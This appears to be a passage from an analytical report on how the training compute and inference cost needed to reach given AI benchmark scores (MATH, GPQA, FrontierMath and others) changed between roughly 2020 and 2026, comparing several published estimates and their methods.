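One pass through Minerva's 38.5 billion tokens of technical text adds about 5%, for a total of 2.7 × 10²⁴.

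There is only an upper bound for o1's training compute. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that most of the leading models since GPT-4, including o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The same is probably true of o1, which came out before o3.

| Landmark | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, start | GPT-2 | About 10²¹ | – |
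| MATH, halfway by voting | Minerva | About 2.7 × 10²⁴ | About 3,000 times |
| MATH, halfway with one answer | GPT-4 | About 10²⁵ | About 4 times |
| MATH, near ceiling | o1 | Probably under 3 × 10²⁵ | Under 3 times |
| GPQA, start | GPT-4 | About 10²⁵ | – |
| GPQA, halfway | o1 | Probably under 3 × 10²⁵ | Under 3 times |
| GPQA, near ceiling | Gemini 3 Pro | No estimate | – |

MATH scores rose from 6.9% to 50% while training compute grew about 10,000-fold, and from 50% to 95% while it grew less than threefold. The second rise was slightly larger on the log-odds scale (2.9 units against 2.6). Compute was not the only cause of the first rise, since Minerva scored far higher than PaLM with almost no extra compute by training on better text. But the second rise needed something other than a bigger training run.

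There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed flagship models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so the later landmark scores on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and the corrected FrontierMath have no compute figures. Spending on training has probably kept growing. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

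### GPT-5 and the size of a generation

GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier. The change in compute between generations has therefore varied, from a 100-fold increase in 2023 to a likely decrease in 2025.

GPT-4.5's pretraining compute is uncertain. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts it at ten times GPT-4's, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. A commenter on the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts it at 100 to 200 times the compute of a DeepSeek model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out to 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

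On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5 used at least ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but improved on it by more than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. GPT-4.5 still did at least as well as its extra compute predicted, according to tmychow, who compared it with the trend across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, in sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters.

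OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its models. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the later stages could cut pretraining to $20 million. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth of what it was.

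According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked time. The methods need many experiments, which are slower on large models, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but its compute figure isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction.

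### Why reinforcement learning complicates the count

A researcher can estimate the compute used in pretraining from the number of parameters and training tokens. Reinforcement learning compute is harder to estimate. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the successful ones. Much of the compute goes into writing the attempts, and developers seldom publish how many there were or how long they were.

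This omission hardly mattered before September 2024, because pretraining typically took about 100 times as much compute as everything after it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could then increase the later compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% after four months and 100% after eight, when an estimate that covered only pretraining would miss half the total. Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year because the later stages would start to dominate the budget.

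It is also unclear which compute counts towards a model's training. A developer can use a large model to write practice material for a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one. Developers also spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025, and its *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final training run was smaller.

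### How fast the compute for a fixed score falls

Better methods and data reduce the compute that a given level of performance requires. To measure this, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within a family in the same way. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute at a fixed capability is:

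e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9, or about sixfold

At a constant amount of compute, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year that the leading models gained.

The range around the sixfold estimate is very wide. The estimated yearly saving is fivefold based on the first Llama family, fourfold based on Llama 2 and twentyfold based on Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range runs from onefold, meaning no saving, to fiftyfold. The Llama 3.1 models gained little from extra compute, so the method attributes more of the general progress to better training. Ho and colleagues could not explain why that family differed and trusted its result less.

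Compounding makes the uncertainty worse. Over the 42 months of the MATH climb, a sixfold saving each year compounds to about 500-fold, and a fiftyfold saving each year to almost 900,000-fold. The method also assumes the same saving for small and large training runs, which the researchers did not have enough data to test.

GPQA provides an actual example in R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining for its May 2025 update, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model:

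6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of GPT-4's pretraining compute and only slightly more than Minerva's. GPT-4 held the GPQA record in November 2023 with 39%. R1, released 14 months later, scored 71.7% in Epoch AI's runs. After correction for guessing, the scores are 19% and 62%, so R1 more than tripled the old record.

The comparison favors R1 in three ways. The estimate leaves out the compute for its reinforcement learning, R1 writes much longer answers than GPT-4 did, and GPQA's questions had been public for over a year when R1 came out. Still, far smaller training runs could have matched GPT-4's older score. If Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate is right, matching GPT-4's general capability would have taken about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by January 2025, an eighth of what R1 used.

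### Inference at a fixed score

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of solving a problem. Reasoning models made it common for the cost per question to rise even as the price per token fell. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, while a newer one costs $5 per million and uses 10,000. The price per token has halved, but the cost per question has risen from 1 cent to 5 cents.

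Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the model's lowest price at the time, recovered from web pages archived between April 2024 and November 2025. They then dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and used the rest to estimate how fast the cost of a given score fell.

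| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval | Price records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

A factor below 1 would mean the cost rose, so the SWE-bench Verified data are consistent with no fall. For the 500-problem subset of MATH, Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost fell 24.5-fold per year.

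The cost of reaching high scores fell much faster than the cost of reaching low ones. On GPQA, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest, so a single yearly rate leaves out most of the variation.

Prices can fall without any reduction in computing, because hardware gets cheaper and competition can force companies to accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked at open-weight models, which any company can run, so profits on them are probably small. Among these models, the cost of a fixed GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year. After removing the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, the best available estimate is that the computing needed for a given score fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

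### The rising cost of record scores

New records became more expensive even as matching old scores became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on each of their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once because a new record can require much more inference. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next gain in score needs 100 times as much inference, a record run costs ten times as much as the last one. Both trends appear on ARC-AGI-1, where the o3 preview's best score in 2024 cost almost 9,000 times as much per task as a higher score did 14 months later.

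More spending may account for about half of the progress on GPQA. Among the models that offered the best score for their cost, the log-odds of the score rose 1.30 a year. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, the rise was 0.68. Holding cost constant made less difference on mathematics, where the yearly rise fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it fell from 1.1 to 0.89. They suggest that these two benefited more from reinforcement learning, which improves answers without necessarily making them more expensive.

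The figure for GPQA depends on which models are in the sample. Among the seven models that set records, the yearly rise was 1.0 with and without the control for cost. Newer record-setters were also more expensive, and seven models are too few to separate the effect of release date from that of cost. "About half" is therefore a reasonable estimate for the wider group but not a firm finding about the record-setters.

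### Why studies of AI prices disagree

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026 by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates a much faster fall. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article, the researchers took five benchmarks, including GPQA and FrontierMath, found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, and counted the tokens it used. The cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year.

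The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The fall averaged 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at that point and 32% a quarter (5-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that a company alone in offering a new capability may be able to charge more until rivals catch up.

GPQA is an extreme example of falling prices. OpenAI's o3 scored 81.25%, or 75% after correction for guessing, at $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, later reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. Pplware reports this as a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, counted from 31 January 2025. But Epoch AI dates o3 to 16 April, and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, so either the date or the model is probably wrong.

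Part of the 725-fold fall may come from a price cut rather than a new model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes an 80% cut in Luna's price on 30 July 2026 to more efficient operation. That date is one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025, so the $0.0004 figure is probably the reduced price. If so, the earlier model cost 145 times as much as Luna before the cut and 725 times as much after it.

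Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs on FrontierMath barely fell until mid-2026, when they dropped steeply. Epoch AI released the corrected problems in June, and scores rose across the board. Unless the researchers kept the two versions apart, the corrections caused some of that drop. Tom's Hardware also reports that costs fell more slowly on benchmarks with randomised elements, which developers cannot easily train for, so some of the 13-fold rate may come from training aimed at the tests.

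*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates something closer to an official price index. It combines 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale and tracks how the listed price per token changed at constant capability. This price fell about 40% a year (1.7-fold) from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

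Zhu's result is sensitive to which benchmarks he uses to place models on a common scale. He flagged six of them because models from different years performed differently on them, as they would if some had trained on the questions. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but it cut one version of the yearly fall in price at constant capability from 59% to 32%. That price also depends on how far apart the models are on the scale.

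Zhu could not determine whether the price per completed task rose or fell. His three estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of the price are −0.48, +0.31 and +0.79, and all three intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to earlier months. The first version of his paper, from August, reported a per-task result, which he withdrew in November.

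| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the record-setting model | Same | 3- to 18-fold rise |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of a fixed score, cheapest model | From 2023 | 13-fold fall |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, all listed models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold fall |
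| Zhu | Price per completed task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear |

The studies differ mainly in which prices they follow. Emberson and Roodman track a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu averages over everything on sale, including old models that few people should still choose. This explains only part of the gap between their results. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a minimum capability, the price per token fell 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the minimum. His minimums were fairly low, and the other studies also found that prices fell slowly at low scores. His price per token also misses savings from models that solve a problem in fewer tokens.

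The choice of formula can affect the estimated fall in cost more than the choice of study. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, fitted trend lines to the cost of reaching fixed scores on Aider Polyglot, a programming test. From the same data, it found that the cost halved every 2.43 months if the fit treated the scatter as error in the cost, every 1.41 months if it treated it as error in both cost and date, and every 1.03 months if it treated it as error in the date alone. Over a year, those are falls of about 31-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold.

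### From first success to reliable performance

On MATH, going from solving half the problems to solving nearly all of them took less than a threefold increase in training compute, if o1 followed the pattern of its contemporaries. This is the most reliable estimate of training compute for any of the five benchmarks, but it depends on an upper bound for a model whose size OpenAI has never published. It also leaves out most of o1's reinforcement learning if the compute estimates cover only pretraining.

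On GPQA, training compute is a poor predictor of the last part of the climb. xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% and GPT-5 scored 84.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, GPT-4.5 slightly less and GPT-5 less still. Inference costs rose over the same period. At a yearly increase of 3- to 18-fold, the cost of record runs would have grown 4- to 29-fold between o1 in September 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

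A user who can check answers can also get a reliable result by repeating the attempt. If a model solves a task half the time, four independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success, at four times the cost. If it solves the task 5% of the time, a 90% chance takes 45 attempts. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls 66% each quarter, the early rate in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, it drops fourfold in about four months and 45-fold in about eleven. Within a year, all the attempts needed for a reliable result may cost no more than a single attempt did when the model first succeeded.

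That calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, which they often don't. On FrontierMath, 32 runs of GPT-5 took 32 times as much compute as one run and still left more than half of the problems unsolved.
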